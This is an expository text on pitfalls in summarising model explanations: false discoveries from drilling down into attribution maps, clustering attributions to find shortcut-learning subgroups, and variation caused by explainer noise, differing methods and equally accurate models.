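Suppose the two halves of a class really differ only in B, and the analyst tests every cell for a difference at the 5% level. A cell with no real difference then has a 5% chance of appearing to have one, so with 1,500 cells, about 75 will appear to differ by chance. Because neighbouring CAM values share input bytes, these false differences will often occur in runs, which can easily look like a header field.

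C's split shows how convincing a false difference can be. All ten of its strong attributions are in the half of the class with B at +6. If they were scattered at random, there would be about a 0.12% chance of all ten falling in the same half. This would be good evidence of a link with B if the analyst had chosen C in advance. But in a map with 1,500 cells like C, we would expect nearly two to split this cleanly by chance.

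In *Visual Data Exploration as a Statistical Testing Procedure*, Savvides, Henelius and colleagues (2023) distinguish comparisons within one view from comparisons between views. A drill-down involves both. The analyst scans hundreds of cells in each map, and every new filter adds another map. An analyst who judges the maps by eye faces the same risk as one who runs 1,500 tests, but doesn't know how many comparisons they have made.

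Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, measured how often people find patterns that do not exist. Their 28 participants explored artificial data with an interactive charting tool and noted any observations they thought were reliable. *To design interfaces for exploratory data analysis, we need theories* (2021) describes these participants as moderately experienced analysts. More than 60% of the insights the participants reported were false.

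Garg and Wang (2022) describe the study's design in their lecture slides. The researchers used a shopping dataset with 12 attributes, such as age and average purchase amount, and a sleep dataset with 10. They built real relationships into six pairs of attributes in the shopping data and five in the sleep data, and generated the remaining attributes independently, so they knew which correlations were real. To check other claims, such as that older people sleep less on average, they generated 100 million records from the same model.

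Participants spoke aloud while they worked, and the researchers recorded their eye movements. Afterwards the participants watched the recordings and explained what they had been comparing. On average, each participant reported 5.5 insights and made another 22 comparisons without reporting them. Most errors were claims of patterns that didn't exist, rather than failures to see real ones.

The 60% figure depends on how rare real patterns are. In the shopping data, only 6 of the 66 pairs of attributes had a built-in relationship. A class of packets that contains both TCP and UDP has many real differences, so an analyst would probably make fewer false discoveries there. The participants also looked at ordinary data rather than attributions, but their process was much like a drill-down. They filtered the data, compared the resulting charts and reported what stood out.

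Garg and Wang also describe three ways of checking the reported insights, all with a significance level of 5%. When the researchers tested the insights on the data that the participants had explored, 11% of those that passed were false. With new data, 4.6% were false. The third method used the original data but required stronger evidence to account for the unreported comparisons, and 6% were false.

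The third method did almost as well as collecting new data, but it would be hard to use in practice. The researchers needed eye tracking and interviews to find out which comparisons people had made, and ordinary software doesn't record which cells an analyst has looked at. *VizRec* (2018) adds the theoretical objection that standard corrections for multiple tests assume a set of tests fixed independently of the data. In a drill-down, however, the analyst chooses each filter after seeing the previous map. The 6% is therefore an encouraging result from one experiment, but other analyses may not match it.

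### Comparing a subgroup with the wrong group

A real difference can also mislead if the analyst compares a subgroup only with the map that came before it. Lee, Dev and colleagues (2019), in *Avoiding Drill-down Fallacies with VisPilot*, call this mistake the drill-down fallacy. They illustrate it with exit polls from the 2016 US presidential election, in which 54% of women voted for Hillary Clinton. An analyst who then selects Black women finds that 94% voted for her, and may attribute the 40-point jump to the combination of race and gender. But 89% of all Black voters chose Clinton, so most of the difference is due to race alone.

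The same mistake is possible with attributions. Suppose a payload byte has a mean attribution of 1 among packets with B at +6, and the mean rises to 5 when the analyst also selects packets longer than 1,000 bytes. The analyst might conclude that the two conditions act together, but if the mean for all long packets is 4.8, B adds almost nothing. The analyst can check this by removing the filter on B and keeping the one on length. In general, a subgroup defined by three filters can be compared with three larger groups, each of which leaves out one filter, but the analyst has seen only one of them while adding the filters.

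VisPilot is a program that chooses the comparison automatically. It measures the distance between two bar charts as the square root of the summed squared differences between their bars. For the votes for Clinton, Trump and other candidates, Black women are 6.5 points from all Black voters but 54.6 points from all women. The program treats the closest larger group as the most informative comparison. It then rates the usefulness of showing a subgroup $V$ as

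$$U(V) = \frac{|V|}{|V^*|}\, D(V, V^*),$$

where $V^*$ is an informative larger group, $D$ is the distance between the two charts and $|V|$ is the number of records in the subgroup. A subgroup gets a high rating only if it still differs from a group that resembles it, and if it makes up a substantial part of that group. VisPilot builds a dashboard by repeatedly adding the subgroup with the highest rating, and it adds a subgroup only if an informative larger group is already on the screen.

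This rule could work for attribution maps, with one cell in place of each bar. Cherepanov and colleagues suggest distances between CAMs for future research. The calculation would have to leave out the cells the analyst filtered on, since the filter makes them differ.

Lee and colleagues tested VisPilot with 18 people who had 1 to 14 years of data analysis experience. The participants studied police stops in Connecticut and autism screenings of 704 adults, using dashboards of ten charts each. The dashboards were made by VisPilot or one of two other methods. One of these went through the subgroups level by level, starting with those that had only one filter. The other clustered all the charts and showed one from each cluster. Each participant saw dashboards from two of the three methods, so 12 people used each method's dashboards.

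Participants who used VisPilot generally came closer to the true values when they sketched a chart they hadn't seen. All 12 compared the missing chart with a group that had one filter fewer, as did four of the 12 who used the clustered dashboards and none of those who used the level-by-level ones. Comparisons with the whole population were common with every dashboard: 11 people made them with VisPilot and eight with each of the others. Of the charts they rated, participants marked 87% as interesting with VisPilot, 75% with the level-by-level method and 70% with clustering. VisPilot had no consistent advantage over clustering when participants ranked the attributes by importance.

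The study supports giving people a suitable group for comparison, but it doesn't isolate the effect of VisPilot's choice of charts. VisPilot arranged its charts as a tree while the other methods used a plain grid, and participants cited the tree as a main reason for preferring VisPilot. The researchers also switched off the interactive drill-down to make the comparison fair, so the study shows how people interpret a fixed set of subgroups, but not whether they avoid the fallacy when they choose the filters themselves.

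### Checking a difference between subgroups

The easiest safeguard is to print the number of samples on every subgroup map. In the VisPilot study, four of the 12 people who used the clustered dashboards misjudged the importance of a group's size, while nobody using VisPilot did. One participant warned that a chart with four filters "might just be one person".

Displays of spread make small groups look more consistent than they are. A map of a single sample has no spread in any cell. For random pairs of samples, the variance is on average half that of the class, and the entropy over ten bins can't exceed 0.30. The map therefore seems to become more consistent as the analyst drills down, even if the filters are unrelated to how the model works.

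A filter can also change the make-up of a group without the analyst noticing. For example, selecting packets by the attribution of one byte might leave only packets recorded on one afternoon. *Adaptive Contextualization* presents a program that measures and displays this kind of selection bias after every filter. In a drill-down on packets, such a display could compare the protocols, lengths and recording times of the selected packets with those of the whole class. Showing how reliable the numbers are also helps. In *Odds and insights*, Sarma, Pu and colleagues (2024) found that displays of uncertainty can improve people's decisions and lead to fewer false discoveries than making no correction for multiple comparisons.

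Random subsets show how large a difference chance can produce. To check the 50 samples with B at +6, a program can draw 1,000 random sets of 50 from the class and compare each set with the 50 samples left over. For each draw, it records the largest difference in any cell other than B, measured in standard deviations of that cell. If the largest difference between the real groups exceeds the recorded difference in 95% of the draws, it is unlikely to result only from searching 1,500 cells. The overlap between neighbouring CAM values doesn't distort this test, because the random sets have the same overlap.

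C's split would pass if C were the only cell in the map, but it would fail in a map with 1,500 unrelated cells like C, because most random draws would contain a split just as clean. Random subsets account for the number of cells in one map, but not for the number of filters the analyst tried before finding an interesting one.

Testing on samples that the analyst has never looked at allows for both. *VizRec* describes testing each finding on an independent sample as the simplest and safest method, but impractical for a program that explores many charts, because the data would run out. A drill-down by hand usually ends with only a few findings, so running out of data is less of a problem. The analyst writes down the filter and the expected difference, such as a higher mean for one payload byte when B is above 5, and tests only that on the new samples.

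Setting packets aside limits the exploration more for some classes than for others. For the file-transfer protocol FTPS, an analyst could use the millions of packets that Cherepanov and colleagues left out. The chat program AIM had no such reserve, so setting aside half of its packets would leave fewer to explore and make rare patterns harder to find.

The new packets should also come from different connections. Packets of the same connection share their ports and often have similar sequence numbers, so a split that only separates two connections would appear again in any random half of the data and pass the test, even if it has nothing to do with the application.

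## Finding subgroups within a class automatically

A drill-down depends on the analyst picking the right cell and range. A clustering program instead compares whole rows of the attribution matrix and groups samples whose attributions are similar across all features. The class summary then has one average per group instead of a single average with a measure of spread.

Whole rows contain patterns that per-feature displays can't show. Suppose the made-up class has another feature, F, split like B, with 50 attributions of +6 and 50 of −6. B and F may or may not split the samples into the same two groups.

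| Signs of B and F | Groups (B, F) | Samples per group | Standard deviation of B and of F | Standard deviation of B + F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always equal | (+6, +6), (−6, −6) | 50 | 6 | 12 |
| Always opposite | (+6, −6), (−6, +6) | 50 | 6 | 0 |
| Unrelated | all four combinations | 25 | 6 | 8.5 |

A glyph map or violin plot would look the same in all three cases, even though the two features together change the class score by 12 units in every sample of the first case and always cancel out in the second. A correlation coefficient would distinguish the cases, but 1,500 features form more than 1.1 million pairs, and a pattern may involve more than two features.

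Group averages can also mislead. If the splits are unrelated and the analyst asks for only two groups, the program may divide the samples by B alone. F then averages 0 in both groups and looks irrelevant unless each group's map also shows F's standard deviation of 6.

### Clustering attribution maps

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) is an early method of this kind. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, named its target after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. The method has four steps and an optional fifth:

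1. Compute an attribution map for every sample of interest. The researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score back through the model and divides it at each layer among the inputs in proportion to their contributions.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Group the maps by spectral clustering.
4. Use the eigenvalues from step 3 to judge how many well-separated groups there are, and inspect them.
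5. Draw each map as a point in a plane, with similar maps close together.

Shrinking the maps saves time and removes noise. Suppose that B is split and the attributions of 1,500 other bytes each vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. The split adds 144 to the squared distance between two samples with different values of B. The other bytes add about 3,000, with a standard deviation of about 110 across pairs if the attributions are normally distributed, so the split is hard to see in any one distance.

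Spectral clustering turns distances into similarities. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a common version, in which the similarity of maps $h_i$ and $h_j$ is

$$s_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The number $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance, and the program can set the similarity to zero for maps that aren't near neighbours. It collects the similarities in a matrix $S$, puts the row sums on the diagonal of a matrix $D$ and computes $L = I - D^{-1}S$. If the samples form $g$ groups with no similarity between them, exactly $g$ eigenvalues of $L$ are zero. If the groups are nearly separate, $g$ eigenvalues are close to zero and the next one is much larger, a jump called the eigengap. The eigenvectors of the small eigenvalues give each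 sample a few coordinates, and an ordinary clustering program can use these to group the samples.

In a class where only B varies, with $\sigma = 3$, two samples have a similarity of 1 if their attributions match and 0.0003 if they don't. The first two eigenvalues are 0 and 0.0007, and the other 98 are 1. The gap comes after the second eigenvalue, so there are two groups.

Lapuschkin and colleagues used SpRAy to examine how an older type of image classifier classified the horse photographs in PASCAL VOC. The classifier's average precision on horses was 80.5%, against 81.6% for a deep neural network, so the benchmark gave no reason to distrust it. SpRAy found four groups. In one, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and similar surroundings. In the other two, one of portrait pictures and one of landscape pictures, it relied on a source tag, the watermark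 present in about a fifth of the horse photographs.

The average map for the class also had high attributions at the bottom left, where the tag usually was. This could lead someone to suspect the tag, but the map couldn't show that the photographs in which the tag mattered formed a separate group.

The result for aeroplanes is a better test of the method, because the researchers already knew about the tag from inspecting single maps. They had looked through the neural network's maps for all 20 classes and noticed nothing wrong. SpRAy then showed large eigengaps for aeroplanes, and in one group the network relied on the padding that makes pictures square, which for aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

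SpRAy doesn't name its groups, so an analyst has to look at the photographs in each one and work out what they have in common, such as hurdles. An average map for each group helps, and *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) computes one for each group of brain scans. The analyst also has to choose the number of groups, which *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) calls a critical decision.

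### Moving features and small groups

Hinns and Martens object that SpRAy groups maps by the position of the influential pixels, not by what the pixels show. A watermark that appears in different places would therefore produce several clusters. For example, if the watermark has an attribution of 8 and everything else is equal, the maps of two photographs with it in different corners are 11.3 units apart, while the maps of a photograph with it and one without are only 8 units apart. The horse tag is a mild case of this problem, with separate clusters for portrait and landscape pictures.

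Lin and Fukuyama (2026), in *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis*, found the same problem with handwritten digits. Their convolutional network labelled 98% of the test images correctly, but its SHAP values formed distinct clusters for only four of the ten digits. In their explanation, the network recognises a stroke wherever it appears, so the SHAP values for the same stroke fall on different pixels in different images.

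Delzer and Bender suggest clustering attributions from a deeper layer of the network, where separate channels tend to respond to separate concepts. This can also distinguish concepts that overlap in the image, such as the colour and texture of a background, but people can't read such attributions as a picture. Clustering the segment tables of Hinns and Martens would be another way to ignore position, provided the segmentation program finds the watermark.

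Small groups are harder still to find. In Delzer and Bender's simplest example, half of a class of handwritten zeros are red, and SpRAy cleanly separates the samples recognised by colour from those recognised by shape. In their main experiments, most training sets had 800 images and the smallest group had only eight, or 2% of its class. SpRAy performed poorly with such imbalance and with complex features. If it links each map to its ten nearest neighbours, every member of a group of eight is linked to at least three maps outside the group, which makes the group harder to separate. SpRAy is therefore less dependable for rare shortcuts, which are also the hardest to see in an average.

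### Clustering by what the model loses without a feature

The groups depend on the numbers that describe each sample. R-LOCO, the method that *Regional Explanations* proposes, replaces attributions with losses of accuracy. For each feature $j$, the analyst trains a second model $f_{-j}$ without that feature and calculates

$$\Delta_{ij} = \frac{(y_i - f_{-j}(x_i))^2 - (y_i - f(x_i))^2}{\sigma_y^2},$$

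where $y_i$ is the correct answer for sample $i$ and $\sigma_y^2$ is the variance of the correct answers. The value is large if leaving out the feature makes the prediction much worse. A clustering program groups the samples by these values, and each sample receives its group's averages as its explanation. A new sample joins the group whose members have the most similar inputs.

The first test used an outcome equal to $X_1 + X_2$ when $X_6$ is at most zero and $X_3 + X_4$ otherwise. The score was the share of the two active features that a method ranked in its top two, excluding $X_6$. R-LOCO scored 97%. Averaging over all samples scored 50%, because it doesn't distinguish which pair is active. Clustering the raw inputs instead of the losses scored 89%.

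On a harder function with two switches and therefore four regions, R-LOCO's score fell to 67%. It rose to 94% with the true groups supplied, so most of the error came from the clustering. The number of clusters mattered little in the simple test. There, *k*-means, which divides samples among a preset number of centres, scored between 96% and 98% with 2, 4, 8 and 20 clusters. Splitting a true group in two barely changes its averages, as long as both parts have enough samples.

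SHAP scored only 41% on the simple function, which seems too low. In a sample with $X_6$ below zero, the exact SHAP values are $0.75X_1$, $0.75X_2$, $0.25X_3$ and $0.25X_4$, and ranking them by size would find about 80% of the active features. The comparison probably exaggerates R-LOCO's advantage, although SHAP gives some credit to $X_3$ and $X_4$ in samples where the function ignores them.

Because R-LOCO squares the errors, it can miss a change in the direction of a feature's effect. If the outcome is $X_2$ for positive $X_1$ and $-X_2$ for negative $X_1$, both features have a loss proportional to $X_2^2$ in every sample, so R-LOCO can't distinguish the two regions. Adding the signed differences between the two models' predictions separates the regions. R-LOCO also needs the correct answers, and it measures how much a feature helps a newly trained model, which may differ from how much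 the deployed model uses it.

To describe the groups, the researchers trained a decision tree to predict each sample's group from its inputs. Its first split was on the sign of $X_6$, as it should be. Some methods instead use a tree to form the groups. *FINCH* (Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke, 2025) describes one called REPID, which splits samples according to the shapes of their individual effect curves, so every group has a readable rule.

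### Clustering SHAP values

*Regional Explanations* also tried clustering SHAP values and averaging them within each group. On a diabetes dataset, these averages were no better than individual SHAP values at finding the features whose removal hurt predictions most. Lin and Fukuyama had more success using clusters to find different ways a model reaches the same prediction.

The generated dataset has 1,500 samples with ten features and three classes. Samples mostly belong to class 1 if the first two features are positive, to class 2 if both are negative and to class 3 if the signs differ, which can happen in two ways. The raw data showed no clusters, but the SHAP values of a decision tree, an ensemble of trees and a neural network each formed four main clusters, two of them in class 3.

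Each sample had 30 SHAP values, ten for each class. Reversing the signs of the first two features leaves the probability of class 3 unchanged, apart from the noise in the other eight. The two routes to class 3 therefore produce the same range of SHAP values for that class. Only the values for classes 1 and 2 distinguish the routes, so clustering the class 3 values alone would miss the split.

The researchers then analyzed data on 2,422 people in an Alzheimer's study, described by 39 features. The SHAP values of a tree ensemble formed eight clusters: three of people with normal cognition, three of people with mild impairment and two of people with Alzheimer's disease. The two Alzheimer's clusters differed mainly in two cognitive tests, the interview-based CDRSB and the 11-question MMSE.

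| Alzheimer's cluster | Mean SHAP value of CDRSB | Mean SHAP value of MMSE | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 1.42 |
| Cluster 6 | 0.97 | 0.31 | 1.28 |

The combined contribution of the two tests is almost the same in both clusters, but the split between them differs. Lin and Fukuyama suggest that treatments aimed at the abilities each test measures might suit different patients. This suggestion goes well beyond the evidence, because SHAP values show which test the model relied on, not what would help a patient.

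The clusters may not reflect real subgroups of patients. A neural network's SHAP values ran continuously from mild impairment to Alzheimer's disease, with no gaps between subgroups. Decision trees change their predictions in steps, which encourages clusters. But the network used only the 737 people with complete records, so the model type may not be the only reason for the difference. Lin and Fukuyama add that UMAP, the program they used to plot the samples in two dimensions, can create false clusters.

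### Clustering simple models

Craig, Huang and Panigrahi (2026), in *Interpretable AI with local distillation*, cluster the coefficients of linear models. Their examples predict quantities, but the method also extends to classification. A complex model, the teacher, first makes a prediction $\hat\phi(x)$ for every sample. For each new sample $x^*$, the program fits a separate linear model to the training data and gives training sample $j$ a weight proportional to

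$$\exp\left(-\frac{(\hat\phi(x_j) - \hat\phi(x^*))^2}{\hat\sigma_\phi^2}\right),$$

where $\hat\sigma_\phi^2$ is the variance of the teacher's predictions. Samples with similar predictions thus count most. The program also pulls the linear model towards the teacher's prediction for $x^*$ and sets the coefficients of unhelpful features to zero.

The researchers predicted the fuel economy of 157 test cars from eight features. The local models had a mean squared error of 5.59, close to the teacher's 5.25 and about half the 10.81 of a single linear model. Their coefficients formed three groups. Cylinder count helped predict fuel economy among the least efficient cars, and engine displacement helped among the most efficient. The single linear model gave both features a coefficient of zero.

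A larger example used 17,322 other genes to predict the activity of the gene BRCA1 in breast tumours. The local models for 215 test patients formed five groups. Two genes that earlier research had linked to tumour suppression, FAM107A and KLF14, each appeared mainly in one group, and the single linear model had used neither.

The weights limit what this method can find. Two samples with the same prediction get the same weights and therefore nearly the same linear model. If B and F always cancel and nothing else varies, the method would hardly distinguish the two groups, whereas clustering SHAP values would easily separate them. The weights also change gradually as the prediction changes. In the car data, the typical local model used the equivalent of 141 of the 235 training cars, so neighbouring models shared most of their data. The three groups may therefore be sections of a gradual trend.

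### Using groups that are known in advance

Sometimes the analyst already knows a sensible way to divide the samples. In *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) built a classifier that detects chatbots posing as customers. They divided customers' messages by dialogue act, meaning what a piece of text does, such as stating where the customer wants a hotel.

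The program computes attributions for words and phrases, matches each to a dialogue act and ranks them within each act. For a new message, the program finds the acts it contains and adds the scores of their top features. Yuan and colleagues call the result semi-global because it summarises many messages, but only the parts that perform the same acts as the new one. For customers stating travel needs, phrases such as "any recommendations?" pointed to a chatbot, and "my wife" pointed to a human.

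The researchers compared these lists with global ones by removing up to 20 top-ranked features from a message and measuring the change in the classifier's output. They repeated this for hotel and travel dialogues, both classes and two ways of ranking features. The lists by dialogue act had a significantly larger effect in all eight combinations.

Part of the advantage probably comes from shared vocabulary. A phrase can affect the output only if the message contains it, and a list made from similar requests is more likely to include the message's words. Such a list is still a better guide to a single prediction. In a survey, 13 people preferred the system's reports to plain lists of attributions in 69% of their answers, but the reports also explained the decision in full sentences, so the grouping may not be the reason for people's preference.

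Known groups have names, and nobody has to choose how many there are. For network packets, the equivalent would be separate averages for TCP and UDP. But known groups can't reveal an unexpected division, such as the one caused by the padding of the aeroplane pictures.

### Checking that the groups are real

Clustering programs can divide data that have no groups. If an analyst uses *k*-means to split E, whose attributions run evenly from −6 to 10, into two clusters, the split falls near 2. The clusters have averages of −2 and 6, and the standard deviation falls from 4.7 overall to 2.3 in each. These averages suggest two kinds of sample, but the attributions form a continuum, as a violin plot would show. A low variance within clusters, which *Regional Explanations* uses to compare clusterings, therefore doesn't prove that groups exist. The silhouette score, which Craig and colleagues used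 to choose three groups of cars, doesn't prove it either. It compares each sample's distance from its own cluster with its distance from the nearest other cluster, so it can't be calculated for a single cluster, and an analyst who relies on it will always choose at least two.

Refitting the local models shows whether the groups depend on chance. Craig and colleagues refitted them 100 times with added random noise and clustered the coefficients each time. They recorded how often each pair of cars landed in the same group, and formed the final groups from those frequencies. The teacher and the weights stayed fixed, so the test doesn't show whether the groups would change if the teacher were retrained. Groups cut from a continuum can also pass the test, because *k*-means would cut E near 2 almost every time.

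To check for a gap between two groups, the analyst can draw a line through their averages and plot a histogram of where each sample falls along it. B would give two bars with nothing between them, and E would give an even block. With 1,500 features and 100 samples, however, *k*-means can split pure noise into groups that look well separated along this line. The analyst should therefore find the groups using half of the samples and draw the histogram from the other half, where a gap that arose by chance would disappear.

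To test whether the groups have anything to do with the class, the analyst shuffles the class labels of the training data, trains the model again and clusters the new attributions. The retrained model can't have learned to recognise the classes, so if its clusters are equally clear, they must come from something else, such as the structure of the inputs. Clusters did survive this test in a study of gene panels.

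Shuffling the attributions tests for joint patterns. If the program shuffles each column separately, every feature keeps its average and spread, but the links between features disappear. When B and F always have opposite signs, shuffling turns the two original groups into four groups of about 25. There are four such groups both before and after shuffling if the signs of B and F are unrelated. With CAMs, the program should shuffle neighbouring values together in blocks, because otherwise their overlap alone will look like a joint pattern.

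None of these checks shows what the model responds to in a group. Lapuschkin and colleagues tested that by editing the photographs. When they removed the source tag from a horse picture, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled it "horse". Removing the tag from the horse picture hardly changed the neural network's prediction.

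## Variation that comes from the explainer or the model

Noise in the attribution method can produce a wide spread even when the samples don't differ. Suppose a feature's true contribution is 3 for every sample in a class, and the method adds random noise with a standard deviation of 2. The attributions then have a standard deviation of about 2, and if the noise is normally distributed, about 7% of them are negative. On a beeswarm plot, the feature would wrongly appear to count against the class in some samples.

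A narrow spread can also mislead, because another explanation method or an equally accurate model might give the same feature no weight. Dividing the class into subgroups can't show this, because every subgroup map uses the same method and model.

### Noise in a repeated calculation

CAMs don't have random noise, because the same network and packet always give the same map, but SHAP values for arbitrary models usually do. Calculating SHAP values exactly requires the model's output for every subset of the features, with the features outside the subset filled in using values from other samples, called the background. With 16 features there are already 65,536 subsets, so programs save time by sampling the subsets and using a small background.

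*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calculated SHAP values five times for the same models and people, drawing 100 new background rows each time. For one neural network predicting whether borrowers would fall behind on payments, two runs ranked different features first for the same borrower 42.9% of the time. On two smaller datasets, the usual top feature ranked first in about 96% of runs. Rankings could also be unstable for high-confidence predictions, so selecting packets by the model's probability wouldn't reliably remove the problem.

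The attributions changed little. The rankings probably changed because several features had nearly equal attributions, so a small shift was enough to reorder them. This noise matters more for summaries that average ranks, such as critical difference diagrams, than for those that average attributions.

A calculation can also be repeatable without giving the intended answer. Replacing the random background rows with 100 cluster centres makes the runs agree closely, but it changes what the SHAP values measure. Hwang and colleagues compared both versions against SHAP values computed with the full training data as background. For a decision tree, they counted how often the top three features differed from the full-data result by more than two slightly shuffled rankings would differ from each other. This happened in 89% of comparisons with cluster centres and 6% with random rows.

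### Separating the noise from the samples

An analyst who explains each sample several times can use the law of total variance to separate the two sources. Let $a_{ir}$ be the attribution of one feature for sample $i$ in run $r$. Over all samples and runs,

$$\operatorname{Var}(a) = \operatorname{Var}_i\big(\mathrm{E}[a \mid i]\big) + \mathrm{E}_i\big[\operatorname{Var}(a \mid i)\big].$$

The first term on the right is the variance between samples once each sample is averaged over unlimited runs. The second is the repeat noise, which is the variance between runs for a single sample, averaged over the samples.

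Suppose the attributions have an overall standard deviation of 3 and the repeat noise has a standard deviation of 2. The variances are 9 and 4, which leaves a variance of 5 between samples, or a standard deviation of about 2.2. Subtracting the standard deviations would give 1, which is too low.

Averaging each sample over five runs reduces the noise variance from 4 to 0.8 but doesn't remove it. The averages would have a variance of 5.8, so the analyst still has to subtract 0.8. Without this correction, even identical samples would seem to differ, with a standard deviation of 0.9. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) warns of the same bias in a related calculation, which splits the variance of benchmark scores into a share due to the version of a tool and a share due to random noise. Chance alone makes the version's share greater than zero.

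Noise also blurs the shape of a distribution, as wide bumps do in a density curve. Normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 6 would merge B's two peaks, but averaging nine runs per sample would reduce the standard deviation to 2 and separate the peaks again.

The calculation is different if the noise shifts all samples together, which can happen when a program uses the same background for every sample in a run. In a linear model, for example, a new background changes the mean that the SHAP values are measured from, so a feature's attributions all move by the same amount across samples. The spread within one run contains none of this noise, so the analyst shouldn't subtract the noise from it.

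The average attribution changes with the choice of background rows, and adding samples doesn't reduce that change. Suppose a feature has a weight of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. With 100 background rows, its average attribution typically changes by 0.3 from one run to the next. With 10,000 samples, the standard error would be only 0.03, a tenth of that change. An analyst can detect the change by comparing averages from several runs with different backgrounds.

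### Methods that measure different things

Repeating a calculation can't settle a disagreement between two explanation methods. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They trace many such disagreements to different definitions, such as what it means for a feature to be absent.

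Suppose a model's output is $2X_1$, the features have a mean of 0, and $X_2$ always equals $X_1$ in the data. For a sample in which both are 3, one version of SHAP replaces an absent feature with background values regardless of the other feature's value. It gives $X_1$ an attribution of 6 and $X_2$ an attribution of 0, because the model never uses $X_2$. Another version uses the model's expected output given the known features. Knowing either feature reveals the other, so each gets 3. Both sets of attributions are correct and free of noise, and they differ because the two versions treat absent features differently.

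If an analyst pooled the two, $X_1$ would have attributions of 6 and 3 for the same sample, and the difference would look like spread. *GRANITE* (2026) instead looks for regions of the data where different explanations agree. In such a region, a subgroup map would depend less on the analyst's choice of method.

### Averaging several explainers

Another approach is to average the methods. Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, assume that each image has a true explanation $\hat{E}$. If $J$ methods give the maps $E_1, \dots, E_J$ with average $\bar{E}$, then

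$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j}\lVert E_j - \hat{E}\rVert^2 = \lVert \bar{E} - \hat{E}\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j}\lVert E_j - \bar{E}\rVert^2.$$

The left side is the typical squared error of the methods. The last term is their disagreement, which can't be negative, so the average map is never worse than the typical method.

The average of several methods can still be worse than the best one. If the true attribution is 3 and three methods give 3, 3 and 9, their average is 5. Its squared error is 4, compared with a mean of 12 across the three methods, but two of the methods have no error at all. The proof also assumes that there is one true explanation. In the example with duplicate features, averaging the two versions of SHAP gives 4.5 and 1.5, which is not the answer to either version's question.

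In tests with five image networks, Rieger and Hansen removed the parts of each image that a map rated most important and measured how quickly the network's output fell. The average map matched or beat every individual method on all five networks. A second version, which divides the average by the methods' standard deviation plus a constant, did slightly better on most of them. This version is harder to read, because a pale pixel may have either a weak attribution in every map or a strong one on which the methods disagree.

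More recent results are less favourable to simple averaging. In *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, an April 2026 conference paper, Xu, Anguita and colleagues combined ten methods that ranked small patches of an image. They then masked the 20 top patches and scored the effect on classification. Lower scores are better. On the ImageNet photographs with one network, the best single method scored 0.34 and the simple average 0.37. The Borda count, a voting rule that gives each patch points for its rank under each method, scored 0.35.

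The Borda count improved to 0.31 when the researchers combined only a subset of the top explanations, chosen so that their disagreements followed the pattern of random error that the voting rule assumes. However, the subset scored 0.37 on a second measure, based on changes in the predicted class, while the best single method scored 0.34. Some of the improvement may come from leaving out weak methods, regardless of the voting rule. Xu and colleagues call their results preliminary, and analysts don't yet have a good reason to assume that combining methods works better than using a single well-tested one.

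### Equally accurate models

Even a perfect explanation describes only the model it was calculated for. Thackshanaramana found that models with the same predictions often have different SHAP rankings, and argues that more data would not always remove the difference. In a linear model, the SHAP value of one feature can't depend on the value of another. A tree model can represent such interactions, so if the outcome depends on them, the two models' explanations will still differ with more data.

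Bensmail's *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (October 2026) shows that models of the same type can differ too, and measures the effect of averaging their explanations. The study used 1,000 genes to distinguish tumours from normal tissue. Bensmail split the data into training and test sets in 100 ways and trained 100 logistic regression models on each split, 10,000 in total. Within each split, the models differed only in how strongly they penalised large weights.

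The models averaged 98.4% accuracy. Strongly penalised models were only 0.21 percentage points more accurate than weakly penalised ones, but the two groups ranked different genes highest. The gene HMGCS2 was among the top 50 for the strongly penalised models in 73 of the 100 divisions, and in none for the weakly penalised models.

This study averages over models rather than over samples of a class. Each row of its matrix is one model's explanation, already averaged over 200 patients who were hard for a reference model to classify, so the differences between rows don't show how patients differ.

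Bensmail simulated 50 researchers who each tried each of ten penalties on ten divisions of the data, averaged the 100 explanations and reported the top 50 genes. On average, a report shared 41 of its 50 genes with the closest of the researcher's models when the explanations came from LIME, and 42 when they came from SHAP. The closest model depended on the range of penalties the researcher had tried. The table shows three ranges, where $C$ is the inverse of the penalty, so a small $C$ means a strong penalty.

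| Centre of the range of $C$ | $C$ of the closest model | Share of 11 strong-penalty genes reported | Share of 4 weak-penalty genes reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0015 | 86% | 0% |
| 0.316 | 0.0215 | 27% | 87% |
| 10 | 3.27 | 16% | 100% |

Across 350 simulated researchers, the rank correlation between the centre of the range and the closest model's $C$ was 0.92. Yet the models averaged in the first and last rows differed in accuracy by only 0.06 percentage points.

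HMGCS2 appeared in none of the 50 reports from the middle range and ranked 113th in the typical average. Only one of the ten penalties in that range was among the strongest, so the other models outweighed the few that relied heavily on the gene. Feature C's few strong attributions are outweighed in the same way. Bensmail averaged signed attributions, so some may also have cancelled out, but uneven sampling is the likelier cause because HMGCS2 appeared in more than 80% of reports when the range centred on strong penalties.

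An average can also combine content that no single model combines to the same extent. Bensmail listed 18 genes typical of the strongly penalised models and four typical of the weakly penalised ones, then calculated the share of each list that a report contained and used the smaller share as its score. For 43 of the 50 researchers, the report scored higher than any model they had trained. The median score was 67% for the reports and 56% for each researcher's best model. The best of all 10,000 models reached 75%. The gap between the medians amounts to only two of the 18 genes, so the reports were not completely different from the models, but nobody had tested the accuracy of a model with that combination.

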